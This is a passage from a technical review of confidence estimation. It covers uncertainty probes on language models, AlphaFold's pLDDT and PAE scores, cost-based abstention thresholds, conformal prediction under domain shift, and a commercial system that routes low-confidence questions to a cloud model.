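*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct support. It separates errors with no basis in what the model learned from errors that follow a strong but misleading association. The hidden states for the second kind largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detectors failed on these errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or not.

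Even when a confidence head succeeds, its success may depend little on the model's own state. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's hidden states for a question to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. Probes that read a different model's hidden states did about equally well on standard tests. Ashuach and colleagues suspect this is because models largely get the same questions right, which would hide any private knowledge a model has.

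The other reading is that better signals or broader training could expose many confident errors. This reading is strongest where the model has the right knowledge but fails to use it. *HACK* (2025) documents such errors made with high certainty. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him, perhaps because it associates him strongly with the record label.

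Tong and colleagues detect such errors by removing influential words from the question and measuring how the model's preference among answers changes. Removing a misleading word that caused an error may let the right answer take over, whereas removing the decisive clue behind a right answer more often leaves no answer clearly preferred. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on these changes had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.671 for SAPLMA, on questions about scientists for which a separate check had shown that the model had learned the relevant facts. Without retraining, the classifier scored 0.931 and SAPLMA 0.612 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

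These are large gains on unfamiliar subjects, though the new questions kept the format of two candidate answers. The method's lead over SAPLMA was small on the math word problems in GSM8K (0.747 against 0.719). It needs many passes per question because it changes the input and observes what happens, so its success doesn't mean a head could find the same errors in a single pass.

Tong and colleagues expect the method to be much less useful when the model has learned something false, which they say explains 48% of the errors on TriviaQA. If a detector couldn't distinguish those errors from right answers, its AUROC could be at most 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 1, or 0.76. But removing words gave 0.949 and SAPLMA gave 0.840, so either many of the errors were wrongly attributed to false knowledge or the detectors could distinguish some of them from right answers. They could do so even if the model didn't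 represent its answers as wrong. SAPLMA may have learned which topics the model gets wrong, and the word-removal method had a second candidate answer to compare with the first.

Two other studies suggest that hidden states contain at least some extra information. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compared several uncertainty signals and found that those from internal states were the best at detecting confabulations, which contain no wording that signals doubt. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used the question, the answer's text, token probabilities and agreement between samples. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, AUROC rose by 0.029 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of its response.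 On a second task, recalling the codes of known security weaknesses and attack techniques, the gain was at most about 0.004, but the baseline was already close to perfect.

The first reading is probably right for many falsehoods that a model learned as facts, at least when they concern a subject absent from the head's training. It is too pessimistic for errors in which the model has the right knowledge but follows a misleading clue. No study here establishes how common each kind is in ordinary use, and the proportions that Tong and colleagues report vary widely between datasets.

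A more decisive experiment would remove consistency as a clue. Researchers could keep only questions that a model answers the same way nearly every time, train a head on many subjects and formats, and test it on subjects and formats not in its training data. A head that relies only on consistency would have an AUROC of about 0.5. A higher score would be evidence of a signal inside the model only if it also beat the score of a head that reads another model's hidden states, because that head could succeed by recognising misleading questions.

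The researchers should also separate errors the model corrects when they reword the question from errors it repeats every time. Detecting the repeated errors in a new subject would be strong evidence against the first reading. Failing to detect them would be less conclusive, since a different signal or a larger model might succeed.

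## Confidence scores in protein structure prediction

Grading is less of a problem in protein structure prediction than in language-model studies, because laboratories can measure where a protein's atoms are. The confidence heads in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's attention-based system, are also very widely used. According to *Fold or flop*, AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, with a confidence score for every amino acid.

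A protein is a chain of amino acids, known as residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold predicts the coordinates of a protein's atoms using its residue sequence and related sequences from other organisms.

### pLDDT: expected accuracy around each residue

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which builds two sets of hidden states. The single representation has one vector per residue, and the pair representation has one vector for every pair of residues. A structure module uses both to produce coordinates and also updates the single representation. The head for pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test) takes as input the final single representation, which has 384 numbers per residue.

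The head predicts a measure of accuracy called lDDT. A residue's lDDT is based on its distances to the atoms within 15 Å of it in the measured structure (1 Å is a tenth of a nanometre). It is the share of these distances that are correct in the prediction to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, averaged over the four limits. If four distances are off by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å, the shares are 25%, 50%, 75% and 75%, and lDDT is 56 out of 100. AlphaFold 2 uses lDDT-Cα, a version that counts only the central carbon atom of each residue.

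*The Annotated AlphaFold2*, a walkthrough of the code and the paper's supplement, gives the details of the head. A small network with two hidden layers returns probabilities for 50 bins, each two points wide. The training loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the bin that contains the measured lDDT-Cα. Only experimental structures with a resolution of 3 Å or better contribute, since blurrier ones would give unreliable labels. The published score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities:

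pLDDT = sum of (probability of bin k × centre of bin k)

If the head gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the bins centred on 91, 81 and 41, pLDDT is their weighted average, 78. Cross-entropy gives no partial credit for a neighbouring bin, but it is a proper scoring rule, so a well-trained head's pLDDT is the expected lDDT. A pLDDT of 80 is therefore an average score, not an 80% chance of being right. It also doesn't show the spread, so a residue certain to score about 70 and one equally likely to score 45 or 95 both get a pLDDT of 70.

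*pLDDT*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute, explains how biologists read the score. When it is above 90, both the backbone and the side chains are usually accurate. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but some side chains are misplaced. Scores below 50 count as very low.

### Two confident halves in an uncertain arrangement

Because lDDT uses only nearby atoms, pLDDT can't show whether distant parts of a protein are in the right places relative to each other. AlphaFold has a separate output for this, the predicted aligned error (PAE). For residues i and j, PAE estimates how far residue j would be from its true position if the predicted and measured structures were aligned at residue i. A linear layer on the pair representation predicts this distance as probabilities over 64 bins.

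Take a protein of 200 residues with two compact domains, A and B, of 100 residues each, and a flexible connection between them. Suppose the prediction gets the shape of each domain almost exactly right but puts B about 20 Å from its true position relative to A. Deep inside either domain, every atom within 15 Å belongs to the same domain, so lDDT is close to 100. If the heads forecast the errors well, pLDDT will be high throughout both domains, while PAE will look like this:

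| Structures aligned on a residue in | Expected error in domain A | Expected error in domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 1 Å | 20 Å |
| Domain B | 20 Å | 1 Å |

A biologist who looked only at pLDDT might trust a surface between the two domains that doesn't exist.

AlphaFold also combines the pairwise errors into one number, pTM. This estimates the TM-score, which measures how well two whole structures match and is 1 for a perfect match. AlphaFold converts each error e to 1/(1 + (e/d)²), where d depends on the protein's length and is about 5.3 Å for 200 residues. A 1 Å error becomes 0.97 and a 20 Å error becomes 0.07, so this protein would have a pTM of about 0.5 despite its excellent pLDDT.

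### How AlphaFold 3 changed the training

AlphaFold 2 produces a complete structure at every training step, so the confidence heads can learn from that structure's errors while the rest of the network trains. AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, generates structures by diffusion, starting from random coordinates. Each training step covers only one of the many diffusion steps, so it produces no finished structure to score.

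Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, solved this with a "mini-rollout", which generates a full structure during training in fewer, larger steps than usual. The training program matches identical chains to their measured counterparts, computes the errors, and uses them as targets for the confidence heads. AlphaFold 3 gives pLDDT for each atom instead of each residue, and adds a third output, the expected error in the distance between each pair of residues or atoms.

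According to *The Illustrated AlphaFold*, the confidence loss updates only the confidence heads, so learning to predict errors can't change the structures. *SimpleFold* (2025) separates the two kinds of training completely. It trains the folding model first, freezes it, and then trains a four-layer transformer to predict pLDDT from structures the model samples. It keeps the 50 bins and the cross-entropy loss. Both designs train the head on the model's own errors, although AlphaFold 3's quick rollouts may contain slightly different errors from the full-length runs that users see.

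### Agreement with measured structures

Jumper and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's scores with structures that laboratories released after its training data cutoff. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, made the same comparison for single residues.

| Score (x) | Measured accuracy | Sample | Correlation | Best linear fit |
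|---|---|---|---|---|
| pLDDT, whole chains | lDDT-Cα | 10,795 chains | 0.76 | 0.997x − 1.17 |
| pLDDT, single residues | lDDT-Cα | 2,756,569 residues in 10,215 chains | 0.73 | 0.967x + 1.9 |
| pTM | TM-score | 10,795 chains | 0.85 | 0.98x + 0.07 |

pLDDT is very well calibrated on average. At a pLDDT of 90, the fits give a measured accuracy of about 89 for both chains and residues. Individual scores are less exact, since a correlation of 0.73 means that pLDDT accounts for only about half of the variation in measured accuracy between residues.

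Although these structures were new, most of the proteins were similar to those in the training data. For a separate test of accuracy, Jumper and colleagues removed every chain with a stretch more than 40% identical to a training protein, which left only 3,144 of the 10,795 chains. The calibration figures cover all 10,795. Abramson and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3's scores tracked accuracy on recent structures, but they did not remove relatives of training proteins either. Both evaluations are mostly tests of near shift, in the terms used for language models.

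### Where the score falls as it should

Many proteins contain disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws them as long loose ribbons and gives them a pLDDT below 50. AlphaFold 3 is more likely to predict false structure there, because diffusion produces sharp local detail even where the network is uncertain. To reduce this, Abramson and colleagues added structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold to the training data, so that the new model would also draw disordered regions as ribbons. Some false structure remains and can look like a real helix, but according to EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, its pLDDT is usually well below 50, which correctly marks it as unreliable.

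A region can get a low pLDDT score because it has no fixed shape, or because AlphaFold lacks the information to predict the shape it has. The score therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and a biologist who treats every low-scoring region as disordered will sometimes be wrong.

PAE can also identify wrong contacts between proteins. In one complex that Abramson and colleagues show, AlphaFold 3 placed two pairs of chains correctly against each other and two other pairs completely wrong. PAE was low for the correct pairs and highest for the wrong ones. That complex was chosen as an illustration, but a test on antibodies gives broader support. Antibodies are hard for AlphaFold 3, so the researchers generated many candidate structures for each one and kept the one with the highest predicted interface score. Across 65 groups of similar interfaces, the chosen structures were significantly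 better with 1,000 random seeds than with five, and they were still improving at 1,000. More candidates would not help if the score ranked them at random, so it must contain information about which candidate is best. Probes on language models had much more trouble ranking programs written for the same problem.

### Where the score stays high on a wrong structure

Some disordered proteins take a fixed shape only when they bind to a partner. AlphaFold 2 predicts a helix with high confidence for one of them, 4E-BP2, even when the input contains no partner. The helix exists only in the bound state, and EMBL-EBI points out that the bound structure was in the training data. The prediction is wrong for the protein on its own but matches the bound structure, and pLDDT was trained only to predict agreement with structures in the database.

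Confidence scores fail more clearly on fold-switching proteins, which have two different stable shapes. *AlphaFold2 has more to learn about protein energy landscapes* examined several ways to make AlphaFold 2 produce both shapes, such as giving it different subsets of the related sequences. With every method, 30% to 49% of the predictions matched neither measured shape. Neither pLDDT nor pTM separated these from the good predictions, and both gave low scores to some correct structures. This failure goes beyond missing a protein's second shape, because the confidence head did not tell accurate structures from inaccurate ones, which is its task.

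Memorisation may explain some of the successes. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) combined more than 280,000 models from versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The success rate was 35% even for fold switchers that were probably in the training data. A later review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, reports that deep learning models in general, like AlphaFold, tend to settle on one dominant shape. Repeated sampling doesn't necessarily expose the problem. The protein cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it, but all ten AlphaFold 3 samples that Abramson and colleagues show for the unbound protein are closed.

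Mutating a protein's sequence tests whether the confidence score drops when the input is no longer physically plausible. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* changed up to 40% of the residues in a set of proteins. AlphaFold 3's structures changed little, and the score it uses to rank predictions stayed high. The study repeated the test on 15 fold-switching proteins, mutating residues that laboratory experiments had shown to trigger a switch. With less than 40% of residues mutated, the predicted structures still had an average TM-score of 0.63 against the originals, which normally indicates the same overall fold.

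The evidence for overconfidence is weaker here than for fold switchers, because nobody has measured the structures of most of these mutants. Natural proteins that differ in 40% of their residues often share a fold, but evolution has removed the changes that would destroy it. Random changes on that scale usually would destroy it, so many of the high scores are probably wrong, though the study can't show how many. The result matters most for protein design, where the sequences are new and researchers often choose which proteins to make in the laboratory because of their high scores.

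Confidence scores can also be unreliable for new binding partners. In *CONFIDE*, Gao, He and colleagues (2025) used Boltz-1, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, to study molecular glues, small molecules that hold together two proteins that would not otherwise bind. The correlation between pLDDT and the measured error was only 0.42 in magnitude. It rose to 0.73 when they combined pLDDT with a measure of how the network's hidden states change during diffusion. Their measure needs no labels, so the network evidently already contained a better signal. But they didn't compare it with PAE or the interface score, and errors in a complex come largely from how its parts fit together, which pLDDT was never meant to measure. The same objection applies to their finding that pLDDT had a correlation of just 0.03 with how mutations affect the strength of a drug's binding to its target.

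### Errors that the target doesn't count

Some structures with high scores are physically impossible. Gao and colleagues found predictions with unbonded atoms less than 1.5 Å apart, which is too close, and pLDDT often failed to flag them. The definition of lDDT helps to explain why. If two atoms are really 3 Å apart and the model puts them 1.4 Å apart, the error of 1.6 Å is within two of lDDT's four thresholds, 2 Å and 4 Å, so the pair gets half credit. If an atom has 100 neighbours and the other 99 distances are perfect, its lDDT is 99.5. A confidence head that predicted lDDT perfectly would therefore give this atom 99.5, even though its position is impossible.

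A measure based only on distances also can't distinguish a structure from its mirror image, because reflection preserves every distance. This matters because many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms with very different effects in the body. Reversing the handedness of one part of a molecule does change some distances to its surroundings, but possibly not by much.

Abramson and colleagues dealt with both problems outside the confidence heads. In a test on proteins with small molecules, they divided a prediction's ranking score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped with the protein. Even so, 4.4% of the predictions had the wrong handedness, presumably because none of the candidates for them was right. These failures can occur on familiar proteins as well as new ones, and more training data for the heads wouldn't remove them. That would require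 a different training target for the heads or a separate check.

### What carries over to language models

The evidence on AlphaFold's confidence scores is hard to match in studies of language models. The labels are measured distances, which don't depend on a grader's judgement. The calibration data include 2.7 million residues, while many tests of language models use a few hundred answers. AlphaFold is also so widely used that independent biologists have looked for failures in proteins they know well, such as fold switchers. Its confident errors are therefore hard to blame on noisy grading or small samples.

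AlphaFold's good calibration is less transferable to language models. Biologists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins by 2021, and evolution makes many new proteins resemble known ones, so AlphaFold's heads mostly work close to their training data. They also have only one task, with one type of answer. Language model users can change the subject, format and task from one question to the next, and the heads on language models did worst under those changes. Factual claims also have no equivalent of lDDT, which gives partial credit for a near miss and so provides a much more informative label than right or wrong.

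A program can also check a predicted protein structure for some errors without a label or a confidence head, which isn't possible for most written answers. It can find overlapping atoms or the wrong handedness from the coordinates alone, however confident the model is.

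## Acting on the confidence score

A system can respond to a confidence score by answering, abstaining, or passing the case to a person or a larger model. The best choice depends on the consequences of each outcome and on whether answers with a given score are still as accurate as they were in testing.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns an average of

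p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L), so the system should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. The threshold is 50% for a loss of 1, 75% for a loss of 3, and 90% for a loss of 9.

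*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same formula in reverse. It proposes that tests state a threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, so that answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds t. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, traces this scoring to Chow's 1970 rule for rejecting doubtful cases. Jiang also proves that abstaining brings no benefit on two-option questions when the threshold is 50% or lower, because one of the two options always has at least an even chance of being right.

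Abstaining usually has a downside too, because the user still needs an answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deducts C points for an unnecessary refusal, which lowers the confidence threshold for answering to (L − C)/(1 + L). With L = 9 and C = 2, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%.

If the system can pass the case to a helper that is right with probability q, at a cost of c points, the same reasoning says to answer only when

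p > q − c/(1 + L)

With L = 9, a helper that is right 96% of the time and a cost of 0.1, the threshold is 95%. The helper's accuracy, q, should be measured on the cases the system would pass on, since these are usually harder than average.

All these thresholds assume a calibrated score. Suppose a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses nine. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 80% of the time, each one loses a point on average. A developer can instead choose the threshold from labelled data, but the average accuracy of the accepted answers is a poor guide because it can hide losses among the lowest-scoring ones. For example, a system might accept 800 answers and get 95% of them right, but only 81% of the 100 lowest-scoring ones. Those 100 answers gain 81 points and lose 171, so the system would do better to reject them.

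A model that answers more questions correctly may still be worse at declining those it should not answer. In tests by Lei and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But it declined 62% of the questions that called for a refusal, while Gemini declined 92%. Gemini scored higher on their main measure, which weights errors by their consequences (0.82 against 0.73). Half of the questions called for a refusal, and language models estimated the consequences of errors, so the ranking might differ in ordinary use.

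Training a model to abstain may also help less than it seems. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of such training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to answer. With a separate score, a developer can simply move the threshold when the consequences of errors or abstentions change.

### How a shift can go unnoticed

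Suppose a developer sets a threshold on familiar data and then uses the system in a new domain, with the same payoffs of 1 and −9:

| | Home domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers accepted | 800 | 700 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 95% | 80% |
| Errors accepted | 40 | 140 |
| Total points | +400 | −700 |

In the new domain, errors have more than tripled, and the system would do less harm if it answered nothing. Without labels from that domain, an operator sees only that the share of accepted answers has fallen from 80% to 70%, which could look like sensible caution on slightly harder cases.

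A higher threshold can fix the problem in a new domain only if the score still ranks answers well there. ProbeDrift's back-off method relies on sequence probability for inputs far from the training data. This limits the damage from a bad confidence head but doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

Operators often want a system to answer at least a certain share of cases while keeping errors among those answers below a limit. A system can meet only the error limit by abstaining on almost every case. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that either certifies that a system meets both conditions in a new domain or declines to certify it. The procedure uses labelled cases from the old domain and unlabelled cases from the new one. It assumes that the mix of inputs may change but the chance of an error on any given input does not.

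The procedure issued a certificate in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when the researchers supplied the exact change in the mix, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the change. They found no violations among the certified cases. In a test on real data, they moved from SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles, to NewsQA, which has questions about news stories, and the procedure did not issue a certificate. By a later estimate, the system could not have answered the required share of questions within the error limit, so withholding the certificate was probably correct.

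### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns scores into sets of possible answers. The developer chooses a coverage rate, such as 80%, and the set will contain the right answer at least that often. This guarantee holds for any model, however poor, if new cases are exchangeable with the labelled calibration cases, as they are when both are drawn at random from the same source. It generally doesn't apply to cases from a new domain.

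Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, use the standard "split" version, which works as follows for multiple-choice questions:

1. Collect n labelled calibration questions that played no part in training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1) × the coverage rate, rounded up.
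4. For a new question, include every option for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose nine calibration questions have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. For 80% coverage, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.60, and an option needs a probability of at least 0.40 to enter the set.

| Probabilities of options A, B, C and D | Answer set | Possible action |
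|---|---|---|
| 0.93, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | A | Answer |
| 0.50, 0.42, 0.05, 0.03 | A and B | Ask for more information |
| 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | Empty | Pass the case on |

The guarantee holds because the right option's score on the new question is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. Higher coverage needs more calibration data. For 95% coverage, nine questions give k = 10, but there are only nine calibration scores, so every option has to go into the set. A useful 95% set needs at least 19 calibration questions.

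Coverage is an average over all questions, so it can be misleading for a system that answers only when the set contains one option. Suppose 60 of 100 sets contain several options and always include the right one. The other 40 contain a single option, which is right in 30 cases. Coverage is 90%, but the system's answers are right only 75% of the time. An operator who acts on single-option sets therefore has to measure their accuracy separately.

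### CONFIDE

Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, apply conformal prediction to the hidden states of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model for classifying text. Their method, CONFIDE, is unrelated to the protein method of the same name. For each possible label, it compares the new input with training examples that the model classified correctly:

strangeness = average distance to the nearest examples with this label / average distance to the nearest examples with other labels

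CONFIDE then computes a p-value from the calibration examples:

p = (number of calibration examples at least as strange + 1) / (number of calibration examples + 1)

A label enters the prediction set if its p-value exceeds the permitted miss rate. If 14 of 99 calibration examples are at least as strange as the new input, p is 15/100, and the label enters a set with 90% coverage, which permits a miss rate of 10%. A user can also look at the nearest examples. For one yes-or-no question that the model couldn't resolve, the distances to "yes" and "no" examples were all about 0.16 to 0.17, and the set contained both answers.

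The reported gains in accuracy are inconsistent. Vellore and Jha say the largest gain for BERT-tiny, a model with about 4 million parameters, is 4.09 percentage points, but their results include gains of about 10 points on CoLA and 27 on WNLI, a small test of pronoun reference. They also chose the layer and other settings for each dataset to maximise the measure they report, which can inflate a gain.

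Their coverage results are more useful as a warning. On BoolQ, BERT-tiny labelled 906 of 1,237 false statements as true. Average coverage was close to the target, but coverage of the false statements was far below it. The basic guarantee allows this because it applies only to the average over all labels.

Calibrating each label separately extends the guarantee to every label. This substantially improved coverage on BoolQ but did not fully fix it. On CB, a dataset with three labels and only about 250 training examples, RoBERTa-large's coverage of the "neutral" label stayed below 50% at every target, even with separate calibration. Vellore and Jha attribute such failures to a lack of exchangeability and recommend checking coverage for each class. The failures occurred on ordinary benchmark data, without a change of domain.

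### Restoring coverage after a shift

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new domain. Suppose the two highest scores in the earlier example come from a kind of question whose frequency, relative to the others, doubles in the new domain. Those two scores now have a weight of 2 each, while the other seven have a weight of 1. If the new question also has a weight of 1, the total weight is 7 + 4 + 1 = 12, and 80% of that is 9.6. The eight lowest scores have a combined weight of only 9, so the cut-off rises to the ninth score, 0.85. An option now needs a probability of only 0.15 to enter the set.

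In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues tested conformal intervals on predictions of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of the measurements. When the researchers changed the mix of test cases, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting restored it to 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

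The weighted guarantee depends on three demanding conditions. The relationship between inputs and correct answers must stay the same in the new domain, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also specifies. The weights must be accurate, and the calibration data must come from a source that can produce every kind of input that occurs there.

Accurate weights are hard to obtain for text. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates them by turning each prompt into a vector and training a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones. Calibration prompts that the classifier labels as new get high weights. This method requires a batch of prompts from the new domain, but not their answers.

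The experiments covered 16 models and 272 pairs of MMLU subjects, with calibration on one subject and testing on the other. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the 90% coverage target on some pairs. Weighting raised every model's median coverage and made the prediction sets modestly larger, but coverage still fell short on some pairs. The weighted method's guaranteed coverage is also below the target by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between domains, which a developer can't measure without labels.

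Adaptive conformal inference, by Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, makes no assumptions about the data. It changes the permitted miss rate after each case:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the rate by 0.45 percentage points, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.05 points. If the rate starts at 10%, the average miss rate after T cases is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000, so the guarantee offers little protection soon after a sudden shift. In practice, the method can react faster. In forecasts of Fannie Mae's stock volatility, it kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while the fixed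 version did not.

The main difficulty is that the method needs the right answer after every case. For stock market predictions, that answer is available the next day, but most chatbot users never report whether an answer was right. If people check only the cases the system passes on to them, the updates won't account for errors among the answers it accepted.

Controlling the long-run average too tightly distorts the prediction sets. Over 10,000 cases, a system with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would average 1,000 misses, with a standard deviation of 30 from chance alone. A method that holds the total much closer to 1,000 has to keep distorting its sets to compensate for earlier luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that this is unavoidable once the permitted deviation in the average shrinks faster than 1/√T. They also show that, with a looser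 limit, a method can protect the long-run average and, if no shift occurs, still be as stable as ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor.

### Checks for a system in use

The most direct safeguard is to label a random sample of accepted answers from the new domain. If 80% of 400 sampled answers are correct, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is then about 76% to 84%, well below the 95% accuracy measured in the original domain. Even 100 answers, with a standard error of 4 points, would reveal a drop this large. The calculation assumes independent errors, so a sample from many users and documents is better than one from a few.

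To choose a new threshold, the developer also needs labels for some rejected answers, since the best threshold may be lower than the old one. The developer can use part of the sample to recalibrate the score and set the threshold, and the rest to test the result. If the score no longer ranks answers well, the developer can use the labels to train a new head. Srey and colleagues found that a few hundred labels were often enough for this. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) proposes using labelled batches to update the main model as well, but only when an update improves accuracy in the new domain without lowering it in earlier ones.

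A separate novelty check can show when to collect new labels. A developer can train a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from calibration inputs, much as Lin and colleagues do. If the classifier does much better than chance, the inputs have changed. The check can't detect when only the right answers have changed. After a change in tax law, for example, users may ask the same questions as before but need different answers.

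Distance from familiar data is less reliable for rejecting individual cases. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) found that distance-based scores gave highly variable results on text from new domains, and rejecting the cases they flagged sometimes worsened performance. It is sensible to send flagged cases for review and labelling, and to keep using the confidence score to rank the other answers.

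Every model update calls for a new test, even if the weights were not retrained. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models with 12 combinations of settings, changing only the temperature and the quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. On MMLU-Pro, with the models running at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used the other combinations, coverage averaged 63.9%, and the worst combination gave 50.8%.

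Changing the temperature can remove an option from the set even though the model itself hasn't changed. If two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, halving the temperature changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, so the second no longer meets a cut-off of 0.40. The size of the effect varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches even raised coverage. Using the highest cut-off from all 12 combinations restored coverage in nearly all cases, but produced larger sets.

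### Cactus: passing hard questions to a larger model

In 2026, Cactus, which makes software for running AI models on users' own devices, released small models with a confidence probe of about 65,000 parameters. After the small model writes an answer, the probe reads the model's hidden states and returns a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below a threshold chosen by the developer, the software sends the question to a larger model in the cloud. The small model's weights don't change, whereas Self-REF, which also routes doubtful questions to a larger model, fine-tunes its small model.

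All the performance figures come from Cactus. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.814 on 12 benchmarks absent from its training data, compared with 0.549 for token entropy. It scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on four audio benchmarks, although it was trained only on text and images. Token entropy is a weak baseline here, with AUROCs below 0.5 on speech transcription. Cactus doesn't compare the probe with sequence probability.

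The table shows the share of questions that a model with about 2 billion parameters had to hand off for the whole system to match the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google cloud model.

| Benchmark | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 15–20% | 25–30% | 40–50% |
| LibriSpeech (speech) | 25–30% | 35–40% | 55–65% |
| MMBench (images) | 30–35% | 40–45% | 50–55% |
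| MMLU-Pro (difficult text questions) | 45–55% | about 90% | not reported |

It is unclear which cloud model received the questions. The documentation names Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the Cactus product page gives the same 16-bit figures for handing questions to Flash-Lite. The figures measure the combined system's accuracy, so they don't show how many wrong answers the small model gave with high confidence.

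Cactus says the same probe works at every quantisation level without retraining, but in its own results on MMLU-Pro at 4 bits, the small model's accuracy fell to 28% and the probe's AUROC fell towards 0.5. A developer who compresses the model therefore has to test the probe again and probably choose a new threshold. The example code uses a threshold of 0.7, but the published results cover ranking, not calibration, so a score of 0.7 may not mean a 70% chance that the answer is right.

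The larger model isn't always the better choice either. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Flash-Lite on GSM8K and on DocVQA, a test of reading documents. Cactus recommends choosing the cloud model separately for each task.
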